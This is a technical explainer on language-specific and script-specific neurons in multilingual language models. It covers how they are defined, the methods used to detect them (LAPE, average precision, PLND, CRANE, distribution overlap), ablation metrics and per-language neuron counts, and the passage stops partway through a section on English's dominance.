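# Language-specific and script-specific neurons in multilingual language models

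## What is a neuron, and what would make one specific to a language or a script?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in many languages. Training adjusts one shared set of weights on a mixture of text, usually dominated by English, and the model's builders do not reserve parts of it for particular languages. Even so, researchers who record activity inside these models find a small share of units, called language-specific neurons, that respond mostly to text in one language. Units that respond to a particular writing system, whatever the language, are called script-specific neurons.

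Researchers study these neurons partly because they may show how one set of weights handles many languages. Models also sometimes answer in the wrong language, and identifying these neurons might offer a way to correct that.

### From text to prediction

Nearly all the models covered here are transformers that predict the next piece of a text from what came before. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. A common way to build that vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit until the vocabulary reaches its set size (Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček, 2023, *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling*). Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several.

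An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector that passes through every layer. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Both blocks read from the stream and add their results to it. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model emits one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. To write in Spanish, the model must therefore give Spanish tokens high probability at every step.

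### The neuron and its activation

Neurons, in the sense used here, sit in the feed-forward block. Write *x* for the vector that enters the block. In its older form the block computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \mathrm{act}(xW_1)\,W_2$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices and act is a simple non-linear function applied to each number. The middle step, $\mathrm{act}(xW_1)$, is the hidden layer, and each of its entries is one neuron. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, write the same formula as a sum, which shows better what a neuron does:

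$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \mathrm{act}(x \cdot k_j)$$

Neuron *j* compares each token's incoming vector with a fixed pattern $k_j$. The result, $a_j$, is the neuron's activation for that token. The neuron then adds a fixed vector $v_j$, scaled by $a_j$, to the residual stream.

Most recent models use a gated form with a third matrix:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = (\mathrm{act}(xW_1) \otimes xW_3)\,W_2$$

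The symbol ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each neuron now has two values that could be called its activation, the gate value $\mathrm{act}(xW_1)_j$ and the product of the gate value and the second input. The product scales $v_j$. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, use the gate value and count a neuron as active when it exceeds zero. Most later work on language neurons does the same. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, use the product and average its absolute value.

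*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that gate values are positive about 25% of the time, while products are positive about 50% of the time because the gate value is multiplied by a second input that can have either sign. The share of positive products is near one half for every language, so a method that counts positive values can barely tell languages apart using products.

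A neuron counted as inactive can still change the residual stream, because SiLU, the usual activation function in gated models, returns small negative values for negative inputs, down to about −0.28. A neuron could have one negative value on English and another on every other language. Its value would then carry clear information about the language, but a count of positive values would miss it.

Definitions of the neuron itself also vary. Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 neurons in LLaMA-2 7B. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, count 1,359,872 in the same model, which equals the total number of outputs from all the weight matrices in its 32 layers, including those in attention. Percentages of "all neurons" from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

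### Why script gets in the way

Two languages with the same alphabet and many related words share a large part of their tokens. French and Spanish both have *animal* and *final*, and many of their longer words differ only at the end. Languages written in different scripts share very few tokens, because a tokenizer matches characters, and Cyrillic and Latin letters are different characters even when they stand for the same sound.

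Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026), in *One Form to Transfer Them All*, measured this for four pairs of languages with one shared vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Their measure is a weighted form of Jaccard overlap, the number of items two sets share divided by the number in either:

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_t \min(c_1(t), c_2(t))}{\sum_t \max(c_1(t), c_2(t))}$$

Here $c_1(t)$ and $c_2(t)$ count how often token *t* occurs in each language. Only English and Spanish overlapped meaningfully. Russian–Polish, Hindi–Urdu and Tamil–Malayalam had overlap at or near zero, although the languages in each pair are related. Hindi and Urdu speakers can understand one another, and both say *kitaab* for "book", but Hindi writes it किताब and Urdu writes it کتاب, with no characters in common.

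Romanization, rewriting a text in Latin letters, raised Russian–Polish and Tamil–Malayalam to about the level of English–Spanish. It raised Hindi–Urdu much less, probably because Urdu spelling omits most short vowels and an automatic converter cannot restore them.

Cruder counts give very different figures. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) found that English and Spanish web text shared 88% of their distinct tokens, and that English and Chinese web text shared 68%. The Chinese figure is so high because a token counts as shared if it appears even once on each side, and Chinese web pages contain many English names and words. Zhang and colleagues removed mixed-language lines and weighted tokens by how often they were used, so their figures are a better guide to ordinary text.

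This is a serious confound in the search for language neurons. Suppose a neuron fires on Hindi and on none of the other six languages in a study. If Hindi is the only one of the seven written in Devanagari, the neuron may respond to Hindi, to Devanagari letters, or to a few very common tokens, and the data would fit all three explanations. Tokens are also poor indicators of language. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023) gives the example of *war*, a noun in English and a verb in German, and sorts tokens by script instead because script is easy to identify from the characters.

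Token identity also affects what a model learns, independently of the language. Kallini and colleagues trained small English–Spanish models on the same sentences and changed only whether the two languages shared vocabulary entries for the tokens they had in common. They fine-tuned each model on an English reasoning task with three possible answers and tested it in Spanish. The model with shared tokens scored 75%, while the model with a separate copy of every token for Spanish scored 43%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

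However, shared tokens do not fully explain transfer between languages. *Beyond Literal Token Overlap* (2025) notes that what a model learns in Hindi carries over well to Urdu, even though measures based on matching tokens place the two far apart.

Distinguishing language-specific neurons from script-specific ones requires texts that vary either language or script while holding the other fixed. A neuron specific to Hindi should respond to Hindi in both Devanagari and Latin letters, but not to Marathi, which is also written in Devanagari. A neuron specific to Devanagari should respond to both languages in that script, but not to Hindi in Latin letters. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses romanized text to divide neurons into script-specific and script-invariant groups, and finds that interventions on the two groups have different effects. Most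 studies of language neurons lack such a comparison, so their "Chinese neurons" or "Japanese neurons" could be specific to either the language or its script.

### Selective, necessary, sufficient

Even apart from script, "language-specific" can mean three different things. A neuron is selective for Vietnamese if it responds more to Vietnamese than to other languages. It is necessary if removing it makes the model worse at handling Vietnamese. It is sufficient if artificially activating it makes the model produce Vietnamese.

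A neuron can be highly selective for a language without being necessary for predicting text in that language or sufficient to make the model produce it. For example, a hypothetical neuron in the second layer responds to the letters ơ and ư, so its gate value is above zero on 70% of Vietnamese tokens and 1% of tokens in any other language. Setting its activation to zero while the model reads Vietnamese does not worsen predictions, because a dozen other neurons add nearly the same vector to the residual stream. If the neuron is held at its usual Vietnamese value while the model answers a question in English, the answer is still in English, because one small added vector does not outweigh everything else in the stream that favours English tokens.

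Selectivity is the easiest of the three to establish because it only requires recordings of neuron activity. It describes a neuron's average behavior across inputs. Wang and colleagues gave models the same content in ten languages and sorted neurons by whether they were active at the last token of the input in all, some, one or none of the languages. On a test of factual knowledge, almost no neuron stayed in the same category from one example to the next.

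To show that neurons are necessary for one language in particular, a study has to intervene on them, for example by disabling them, and show that performance falls more in that language than in others. When Wang and colleagues disabled the neurons active in all ten languages, task performance fell by up to 91.6%. Those neurons are necessary for Vietnamese, but they are not specific to it because the other languages need them too.

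Le and Li (2026) argue in *CRANE* that the field has often assumed that neurons selective for a language are necessary for it. In LLaMA-2 7B, they switched off the Vietnamese neurons picked by LAPE, a score that favours neurons active for only one or two languages. Accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test rose from 37.2% to 38.3%. When they instead switched off neurons chosen for their contribution to the model's Vietnamese output, accuracy dropped to 22.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Switching off this second set also lowered English accuracy on a different test from 45.8% to 35.2%, so these neurons were not exclusive to Vietnamese.

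Tang and colleagues, who introduced LAPE, had found that switching off the neurons it selects does harm performance, mainly in the matching language. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Tang's group tested how well the model predicts running text, and a model can get worse at that without losing points on a multiple-choice test.

To test sufficiency, Kojima and colleagues fixed a set of neurons at the median values they take on German text, for example, and checked whether the model then wrote German. A positive result would not show that those neurons are necessary, since the model may ordinarily produce German in another way. Tests of necessity and sufficiency both tend to involve hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, so their results apply to the set, and any single neuron in it may have no effect.

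### Measuring the damage

Switching a neuron off is called ablation: the researcher replaces its activation with zero, or with an average value, and runs the model again. The usual measure of harm is negative log-likelihood. For each token in a test text, take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and average the negative natural logarithms:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

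This average is measured in nats, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of this average, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

Suppose a Vietnamese text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The mean negative log-likelihood is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.83. An ablation then halves every probability. The mean negative log-likelihood rises by 0.69 to 1.73, and the perplexity doubles to 5.66. If the same ablation raises the mean negative log-likelihood of an English text only from 1.04 to 1.05, the damage is selective.

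The experiment also needs a control, because removing any few thousand neurons does some harm. Armstrong and colleagues ablate an equally large random set and subtract its effect. If ablating the random set raises the loss on Vietnamese by 0.02 nats, the net damage in the example is 0.67 nats.

The two measures can make the same change look different. Halving every probability always adds 0.69 nats, but it adds 5 points of perplexity to a model that starts at 5 and 20 points to one that starts at 20. The same proportional drop in probability therefore raises perplexity more in languages the model already predicts badly. Both measures are also averages per token, and tokenizers split some languages into much smaller pieces than others. Zhang and colleagues found that Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam took about three times as many tokens in their own scripts as in Latin letters. Comparing a language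 with itself before and after an ablation is safer than comparing raw scores between languages.

The replacement value also matters. Setting a neuron to zero effectively turns it off if it is usually near zero and rises for one language, but raises its activation if it normally rests at −0.2. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* therefore substitutes the neuron's average over the other languages, which removes what is specific to the target language and keeps the value within its normal range.

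### How the question arose

According to Kojima and colleagues, earlier studies mostly looked for neurons that several languages share, such as ones that track grammar or facts in all of them, rather than neurons specific to one language. In 2019, Anthony Bau and colleagues identified important neurons in machine translation models and changed the output by controlling them. Much of the work that followed used encoder models such as multilingual BERT, which turn text into vectors for tasks like classification and do not generate text.

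They give a reason to expect models that generate text to differ from encoders. An encoder can discard information about the input's language once it has represented the meaning. A generator must eventually produce text in a particular language, so some part of it must handle that language's words and grammar.

In 2024, two teams used different rules to identify language-specific neurons. Tang and colleagues, who studied LLaMA-2, BLOOM and several other models, selected neurons by how often they are active in each language. Kojima and colleagues, who studied XGLM, BLOOM and LLaMA-2 in six languages, selected neurons by how well their average output separates sentences in one language from sentences in the others. They kept neurons whose values fall for the target language as well as those whose values rise. Tang and colleagues described their work as the first on language-specific regions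 inside large language models, but this is only loosely true, since Wang and colleagues credit Sunit Bhattacharya and Ondřej Bojar with dividing neurons into shared and language-specific groups in 2023.

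## How are language-specific neurons detected?

In every detection method, researchers run text in several languages through the model, record a number for each neuron, and condense those numbers into a score. They then use a cut-off on the score to choose which neurons to label "language-specific". The methods differ in what they record for each neuron, how they compare languages, and where they set the cut-off. These choices greatly affect which neurons get the label. On one model, two of the methods below share only 15% of the neurons that either one selects.

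### Firing rates and entropy (LAPE)

Tang and colleagues record only whether a neuron fires, meaning that its gate value is above zero. The activation probability of neuron *j* in language *k* is the share of that language's tokens on which it fires:

$$p_j^k = \Pr(\text{gate value of } j > 0 \mid \text{language } k)$$

They estimated these firing rates from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. The next step divides each neuron's rates by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and takes the entropy of the result:

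$$\tilde{p}_j^k = \frac{p_j^k}{\sum_m p_j^m}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k \tilde{p}_j^k \ln \tilde{p}_j^k$$

The entropy is zero if the neuron fires in only one language. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, if the neuron fires equally often in all of them. For three languages the maximum is about 1.10. Three hypothetical neurons show how the score behaves:

| Neuron | Vietnamese | English | French | Normalised rates | Entropy |
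|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often active, mostly on Vietnamese | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.86, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.51 |
| Often active on everything | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.36, 0.33, 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Almost never active | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.86, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.51 |

The neuron that fires on only six Vietnamese tokens in a thousand gets the same low entropy as the one that fires often on Vietnamese, because normalisation keeps only the ratios between languages. The rarely active neuron probably does very little, so LAPE also requires a neuron to exceed a minimum firing rate in at least one language. Tang and colleagues set this minimum at the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model, which was 0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B, so only the frequently active neuron would pass.

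LAPE then keeps the neurons with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of all neurons in the model. In LLaMA-2 70B, this gave about 23,000 out of 2.29 million neurons, the full 1%, which suggests that the threshold removes rarely firing neurons before the ranking rather than after. A selected neuron belongs to every language in which its firing rate exceeds the threshold, so it can belong to more than one. Later work does not always follow this rule. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, the LAPE counts for seven languages add up to exactly the number of selected neurons, so each neuron must have been assigned to a single language.

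The method takes little compute and does not need translations, task data or training. It runs plain text labeled by language through the model once and keeps a count for each neuron and language.

Because LAPE relies on ratios of firing rates, it misses some neurons that distinguish languages well. A neuron that fires on 95% of Vietnamese tokens and 40% of English and French tokens has an entropy of 1.01, close to the maximum of 1.10. LAPE also misses neurons that rarely fire for one language but often fire for the others. With seven languages, a neuron that fires on 5% of English tokens and 60% of tokens in each of the other six has an entropy of 1.84, against a maximum of 1.95. Its firing rate over a few sentences would still identify English almost perfectly. LAPE also counts only values above zero, so it ignores any difference between languages that lies entirely below zero.

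Tang and colleagues compared LAPE with three other rules on LLaMA-2 7B. One selected neurons that fire on more than 95% of a language's tokens, so it also admitted neurons that fire on everything. Another replaced the firing rate in the entropy formula with the mean activation. The third, which took the most compute, fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on 52,000 instructions in each language and compared how much each weight had changed. Only LAPE produced sets of neurons whose removal mainly harmed performance in the matching language.

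### Neurons as language classifiers

Kojima and colleagues treated each neuron as a classifier for texts in one language. They took 500 short texts in each of six languages from a paraphrase dataset and a translation dataset, and averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in each text. To score a neuron for German, they ranked all 3,000 texts by this average and checked how close to the top the German texts were.

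The measure is average precision. Going down the ranking, one computes at each German text the share of German texts so far, and then averages these shares:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{i}{r_i}$$

Here *n* is the number of German texts and $r_i$ is the rank of the *i*-th one. If two of six texts are German and they rank first and third, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. If they rank fifth and sixth, it is (1/5 + 2/6)/2, or 0.27.

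In a sample of 3,000 texts, 500 of them German, a neuron scores 1 if its value is higher on every German text than on any other text. A neuron unrelated to German scores about 0.17, the share of German texts in the sample. A neuron whose value is lower on every German text than on any other text scores about 0.09. A very low score is also informative, because it means the neuron's value reliably drops on German.

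The score comes from *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* (2021), in which Xavier Suau Cuadros, Luca Zappella and Nicholas Apostoloff used it to find "expert units" whose response predicts whether a concept is present in the input. They took each unit's maximum response over a text and kept only the highest-scoring units. Kojima and colleagues instead took the mean, because a language should show throughout a text and not only at one word, and kept the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring units for each language. The lowest-scoring units include neurons that LAPE misses because their activation drops for one language.

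Average precision depends only on the order of the texts. If a neuron's average is 0.011 on every German text and 0.010 on every other text, it gets a perfect score, even though such a small difference may not affect the model's behavior. The score also misses neurons whose value on German lies between their values on other languages, because the German texts fall in the middle of the ranking.

Kojima and colleagues score the outputs of every weight matrix, including those in attention. In LLaMA-2 7B, each layer has two matrices with 11,008 outputs, which feed the hidden layer, and five with 4,096 outputs, of which four are in attention and one is the last matrix in the feed-forward block. The outputs of those five matrices, nearly half of the total, are entries of the attention block's internal vectors or of the vectors that a block adds to the residual stream, rather than neurons in the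 sense used here.

### Detection by deactivation (PLND)

A neuron can respond strongly to a language and still add almost nothing to the residual stream. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, therefore score each neuron by what changes when it is gone. They call their method parallel language-specific neuron detection, or PLND. For them a neuron is a single row or column of a weight matrix, in attention or in the feed-forward block. Its importance for a document *c* is the size of the change in its layer's output when they set that row or column to zero:

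$$\mathrm{Imp}(N \mid c) = \lVert T_{\setminus N}(h) - T(h) \rVert_2$$

Here *h* is the layer's input, *T* is the layer, and $T_{\setminus N}$ is the layer without the neuron. A neuron belongs to a language if its importance reaches a fixed threshold on every document in that language. Zhao and colleagues used web text from the OSCAR corpus.

Removing neurons one at a time would take hundreds of thousands of runs per document, so the method uses a shortcut. Removing a hidden unit takes away exactly the term $a_j v_j$ that it adds to the residual stream. Its importance on one token is therefore

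$$\lvert a_j \rvert \cdot \lVert v_j \rVert$$

and a single ordinary pass gives this value for all hidden units at once. For the attention matrices that decide which earlier tokens to read, the shortcut is only approximate: it measures the change in the attention weights, not in the layer's output.

For a feed-forward neuron, PLND's deactivation score is the size of the activation times the length of the neuron's output vector. One advantage over firing rates is that a neuron with a short output vector gets a low score however often it fires. But PLND measures only the change in the layer's own output, so it doesn't show whether later layers cancel or use that change. It also scores the columns of one feed-forward matrix and the rows of the next separately. Zeroing column *k* of the first has the same effect as zeroing row *k* of the second, so a count can include the same hidden unit twice.

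A bigger weakness is that the selection rule does not compare languages. A neuron that matters on every document in every language satisfies it for French, Chinese and Russian alike. Zhao and colleagues compared their sets with random sets of the same size and found that removing the random sets did no harm. This shows that the selected neurons are important, but not that they are language-specific. Their tests on separate parts of the model provide better evidence. When they removed language-specific neurons from the early layers, English reading comprehension held steady while performance in other languages got worse.

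Requiring a neuron to matter on every document also makes the result depend on the number of documents. Adding documents can only shrink the set of selected neurons, and a single unusual document can remove a neuron that matters on all the others.

### A class for neurons that several languages share

LAPE favours neurons with one or two languages and treats the rest as general. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs’ Multilingual Capabilities?*, point out that many neurons fit neither description, because they fire often in several languages but not in all. They call these language-related neurons, and they revise the score to capture them:

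$$\mathrm{score}_j = \mathrm{LAPE}_j - \lambda \max_k p_j^k$$

The added term favors neurons that fire often in at least one language. Its weight λ is set automatically for each model to exclude neurons active in all languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* obtained λ = 0.341 for Llama-3.1-8B this way. With this value, the frequent Vietnamese neuron in the example above scores 0.30, the rare one 0.51 and the general one 0.89, whereas plain entropy gave the frequent and rare neurons the same score.

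Zhang, Lai and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, as in LAPE. For each of these neurons, they count the languages in which its firing rate is in the top 5% of all rates. They classify the neuron as language-specific if it reaches this level in one language, language-related if it does so in several but not all, and general if it does so in all of them.

With this count, a small difference in activation rate can change a neuron's label. If the threshold is 0.515, a neuron with rates of 0.60 on Spanish and 0.51 on French is Spanish-specific, but if its French rate rises to 0.52, it becomes a Spanish–French neuron. The revised score also still relies on the sign of the gate value, so it misses the same quiet and below-zero neurons as LAPE.

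They also chose an unusual kind of text. To study multilingual reasoning, they recorded activity while the model read answers to maths problems in ten languages. These answers contain many numbers and a narrow vocabulary, so a neuron for Thai narrative or place names might hardly fire on them.

### Share of mean activation

Armstrong and colleagues drop the zero line altogether. For each language they average the absolute value of the product of the gate value and the second input. The neuron's share for language *d* is this average divided by the sum over all languages:

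$$\sigma_{d,j} = \frac{M_{d,j}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',j}}$$

One study compared neurons' average activity on English, Spanish, Chinese and program code. A neuron's share for a language is its average on that language divided by the sum of its four averages, so a neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each. A neuron that averages 0.30 on Chinese and 0.05 on each of the others has a Chinese share of 0.67. The study counted a neuron as strongly selective if its largest share exceeded 0.60. Before ranking, it excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activity overall, because removing them from the model harms every language.

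Armstrong and colleagues build the sets for their experiments from the top 2% of neurons by share for each of the four domains, rather than applying their own 0.60 threshold. The four sets barely overlap, so together they hold about 8% of all neurons. But only 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons, depending on the model, have a share above 0.60 for any domain, so at most about one in seven of the neurons in these sets is strongly selective by the paper's own standard. Removing the sets still had very selective effects, so either a minority of their neurons causes most of the effect or a weaker preference is enough to produce it.

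Taking the absolute value lets the score work on the product, where counting positive values fails, but it discards the sign. A neuron that averages +0.3 on Spanish and −0.3 on English pushes the residual stream in opposite directions for the two languages, but its score shows no preference for either. A few tokens with very large values can also produce a high average, so a high share does not mean the neuron is active throughout a text.

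### Overlap between whole distributions

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (September 2026) reduces the data much less. For each neuron and language it keeps a histogram of all gate values, positive and negative. It then measures how far the histograms of two languages *k* and *m* overlap:

$$S_j[k,m] = \int \min\big(p_j^k(v),\, p_j^m(v)\big)\, dv$$

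Here $p_j^k(v)$ is the density of gate value *v* in language *k*. The overlap is 1 if the two languages produce identical distributions and 0 if they never produce the same value.

The method next splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. It assigns the neuron to the smaller group, but counts it as a language neuron only if this largest overlap is in the bottom 1% of overlap values in the model. A language neuron is a single-language neuron if the smaller group has one member, and a multi-language neuron otherwise.

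Suppose a neuron's gate value is always either −0.25 or −0.05. It is −0.25 on 80% of English tokens, 10% of French tokens and 15% of Spanish tokens. The overlap between English and French is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, between English and Spanish 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35, and between French and Spanish 0.10 + 0.85 = 0.95. The largest overlap between English and either of the other languages is 0.35, which is below the 0.40 cut-off used for Llama-3.1-8B, so this would count as an English neuron. LAPE could not detect it, because the neuron never fires in any of the three languages.

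A cut-off of 0.40 means that, for a random token from either of two languages on opposite sides of the split, the neuron's gate value alone is enough to identify the right language at least 80% of the time.

The difference from LAPE is clearest for English. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE assigned 61 neurons to English and the overlap method assigned 188, of which 70% have a negative average gate value on English text. Across all 188, the gate value averages 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other six languages. Many of these neurons are thus active on the other languages but not on English. It is debatable whether they should be called "English neurons", but they do carry information about English, and firing-rate entropy is badly suited to finding them.

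The two methods selected different neurons from the same model and text. LAPE picked 4,587 and the overlap method 2,972 single-language neurons, with only 989 in common, a Jaccard overlap of 0.15. Part of the difference comes from definitions, because the overlap method puts another 654 neurons in a multi-language class. Even if LAPE had picked all 654, counting them as matches would raise the Jaccard overlap only to 0.25. The 989 shared neurons had the most selective effects in ablation tests, so agreement between the methods may identify language-specific neurons better than either score alone.

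Most technical settings of the overlap method have little effect on which neurons it selects. The selection hardly changed between 50 and 800 histogram bins. Three other measures of difference between distributions, all of which ignore the scale of the activations, selected nearly the same neurons, with Jaccard overlaps of 0.92 to 0.99. Two measures that give more weight to large absolute distances agreed much less, with overlaps of 0.47 and 0.58. The method needed only 100,000 tokens per language, but it has so far covered just seven languages, and only models with gated feed-forward blocks.

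### Contribution to the output (CRANE)

All the scores so far use information from the neuron itself or its own layer. Le and Li instead estimate how much each neuron contributes to the model's final output. Their method, CRANE, uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of a prediction and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same. If a unit's value of 6 came from inputs of 4 and 2, those inputs receive two thirds and one third of its relevance. Attention needs additional rules, which Le and Li take from earlier work.

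This gives each neuron one relevance value per text. For each language, Le and Li then compute the kurtosis of the neuron's values $R$ over many texts:

$$\mathrm{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when most values lie close together and a few lie far away. They normalise it within each layer and look for neurons with a high value in the target language and low values in the others. Their reasoning is that a neuron a language needs will show a more concentrated or heavy-tailed pattern of relevance in that language.

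The formula does not fit this reasoning very well. Kurtosis subtracts the mean and divides out the scale, so it does not measure how much a neuron contributes on average. A neuron that contributes to only one Vietnamese text in a hundred has a kurtosis of about 98. A neuron that contributes 0.9 to half of all Vietnamese texts and 1.1 to the other half has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible, even though it contributes to every text. CRANE may therefore favour neurons for rare words or topics over neurons that support the language throughout.

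Le and Li use kurtosis only to pick candidate neurons, which they then test by ablation, and they acknowledge that other statistics might work better. On their benchmarks, these candidates proved more important than those selected by LAPE. Even a highly relevant neuron may not be necessary, since other neurons may compensate for its removal. The evidence so far covers English, Chinese and Vietnamese in one model family.

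### What the methods measure

| Method | What it records | How it compares languages | What it selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE (Tang and colleagues) | How often the gate value is above zero | Entropy of the firing rates | Lowest 1%, with a high firing rate in at least one language |
| Average precision (Kojima and colleagues) | Mean output over a text | Rank of target-language texts among all texts | Best 1,000 and worst 1,000 per language |
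| PLND (Zhao and colleagues) | Change in the layer's output without the neuron | No comparison | All above a threshold on every document |
| Revised entropy (Zhang, Lai and colleagues) | How often the gate value is above zero | Entropy minus the weighted highest rate | Lowest 1%, sorted by number of languages |
| Activation share (Armstrong and colleagues) | Mean absolute activation, using the product | Each language's share of the total | Top 2% per language |
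| Distribution overlap (*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*) | All gate values, including negative ones | Largest overlap between two groups of languages | Neurons below the bottom 1% of overlap values |
| CRANE (Le and Li) | Estimated contribution to the final output | Kurtosis in the target language against the others | High in the target language, low elsewhere |

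### Languages, corpus and cut-off

Except for PLND, all of these methods define specificity relative to the other languages in the study. Tang and colleagues state this as a limitation of LAPE, which gives no score when only one language is studied. Adding a language can also remove a neuron from the results. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of Spanish and Portuguese tokens and 5% of English and Chinese tokens. In a study of Spanish, English and Chinese, its entropy is 0.51 and it appears specific to Spanish. With Portuguese included, its entropy rises to 0.96 and it may no longer be in the lowest 1%.

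The same effect occurs in real data for Chinese. The overlap method found only 27 single-language neurons for Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B, because 93% of the neurons it linked to Chinese were also linked to another language, usually Japanese. In a study without Japanese, many of these shared neurons would probably have counted as Chinese-specific. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case among 11 programming languages and English, where identifying specific neurons was not feasible for programming languages that closely resemble several others.

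Both the choice of languages and the number of them affect which neurons are detected. A neuron that is six times as active on Chinese as on each other language has a Chinese share of 0.67 among four languages and 0.50 among seven. It therefore meets Armstrong's threshold of 0.60 only in the smaller study, even though it behaves the same way in both.

The corpus matters because texts in different languages usually differ in more than language. Wikipedia editions cover different subjects, so a neuron that responds to biology or sports results could look specific to a language whose edition has many such articles. Armstrong and colleagues took their English from Wikipedia, their Spanish and Chinese from a translation dataset, and their code from a set of programming problems, so some "English" neurons may respond to encyclopaedic prose. Kojima's texts are less prone to this problem because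 both source datasets contain translations of the same material into all six languages.

The amount of text is a smaller concern, at least for firing rates. If tokens were independent, 100,000 of them would be enough to estimate a rate near 0.5 to within about 0.3 percentage points. Neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the real error is larger, but a thousand times more text is unlikely to change many labels. More varied text would probably help more than a longer sample of the same kind.

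The cut-off determines how many neurons a study finds. LAPE returns 1% of a model's neurons because Tang and colleagues chose 1%, and it would return 1% even in a network with random weights. Kojima's method always returns 2,000 units per language, even for German in BLOOM, although German was not one of that model's intended training languages. These figures reflect the methods' settings and are not evidence that a language occupies 1% of a model. Tang and colleagues also tried shares of up to 10% for French. Removing larger sets did more damage to both French and Spanish, so there was no natural boundary at 1%.

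A fixed cut-off is more informative because it can select no neurons at all. Armstrong and colleagues also applied their 0.60 cut-off to four academic subject areas, using only English text, and none of the 939,008 neurons in three models passed. For the three languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of the neurons in each model passed. Both comparisons had four categories, so the number of categories cannot explain the difference.

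## How many neurons does each language have, and which languages share them?

In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found 836 neurons for English and between 4,980 and 6,154 for each of six other languages. These counts add up to 34,527, but LAPE selected only about 23,000 different neurons, so the average selected neuron belongs to 1.5 languages. LAPE's 1% cut-off fixes how many different neurons are selected, so only their division among the languages is informative.

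| Language | Share of LLaMA-2 training data | Neurons in LLaMA-2 70B | Share of BLOOM training data | Neurons in BLOOM 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.70% | 836 | 33.68% | 445 |
| French | 0.16% | 6,082 | 14.46% | 680 |
| Chinese | 0.13% | 5,153 | 18.13% | 653 |
| Spanish | 0.13% | 6,154 | 12.16% | 918 |
| Japanese | 0.10% | 5,216 | 0% | not studied |
| Vietnamese | 0.08% | 4,980 | 3.04% | 551 |
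| Indonesian | 0.03% | 6,106 | 1.39% | 2,823 |

Among languages other than English, the amount of training data does not predict the number of language-specific neurons well. LLaMA-2's data had about five times as much French as Indonesian, yet the two languages have almost the same number of neurons. In BLOOM, Indonesian has the least data and by far the most neurons, but Vietnamese, with the second least data, has fewer neurons than Chinese, French or Spanish.

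### Why English has so few

English has the fewest language-specific neurons in both LLaMA-2 and BLOOM, although it makes up nine tenths of LLaMA-2's training data and a third of BLOOM's. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in four newer models and got the same result. English had between 32 and 61 neurons, while every other language had at least 130 in every model. When they selected 5% of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B instead of 1%, the English count rose only from 61 to 151, while the German count rose from 284 to 1,965.

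Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs few neurons of its own because it dominates the training data. On this view, the model does most of its processing in a form close to English and needs extra neurons to convert other languages into that form and back.

To look for signs of this dominance, they took translations of the same questions and computed a vector for each text at each layer. They then moved every text from its own language *k* to a target language *c* by swapping the average vectors of the two languages:

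$$\hat{h}_k = h_k - v_k + v_c$$

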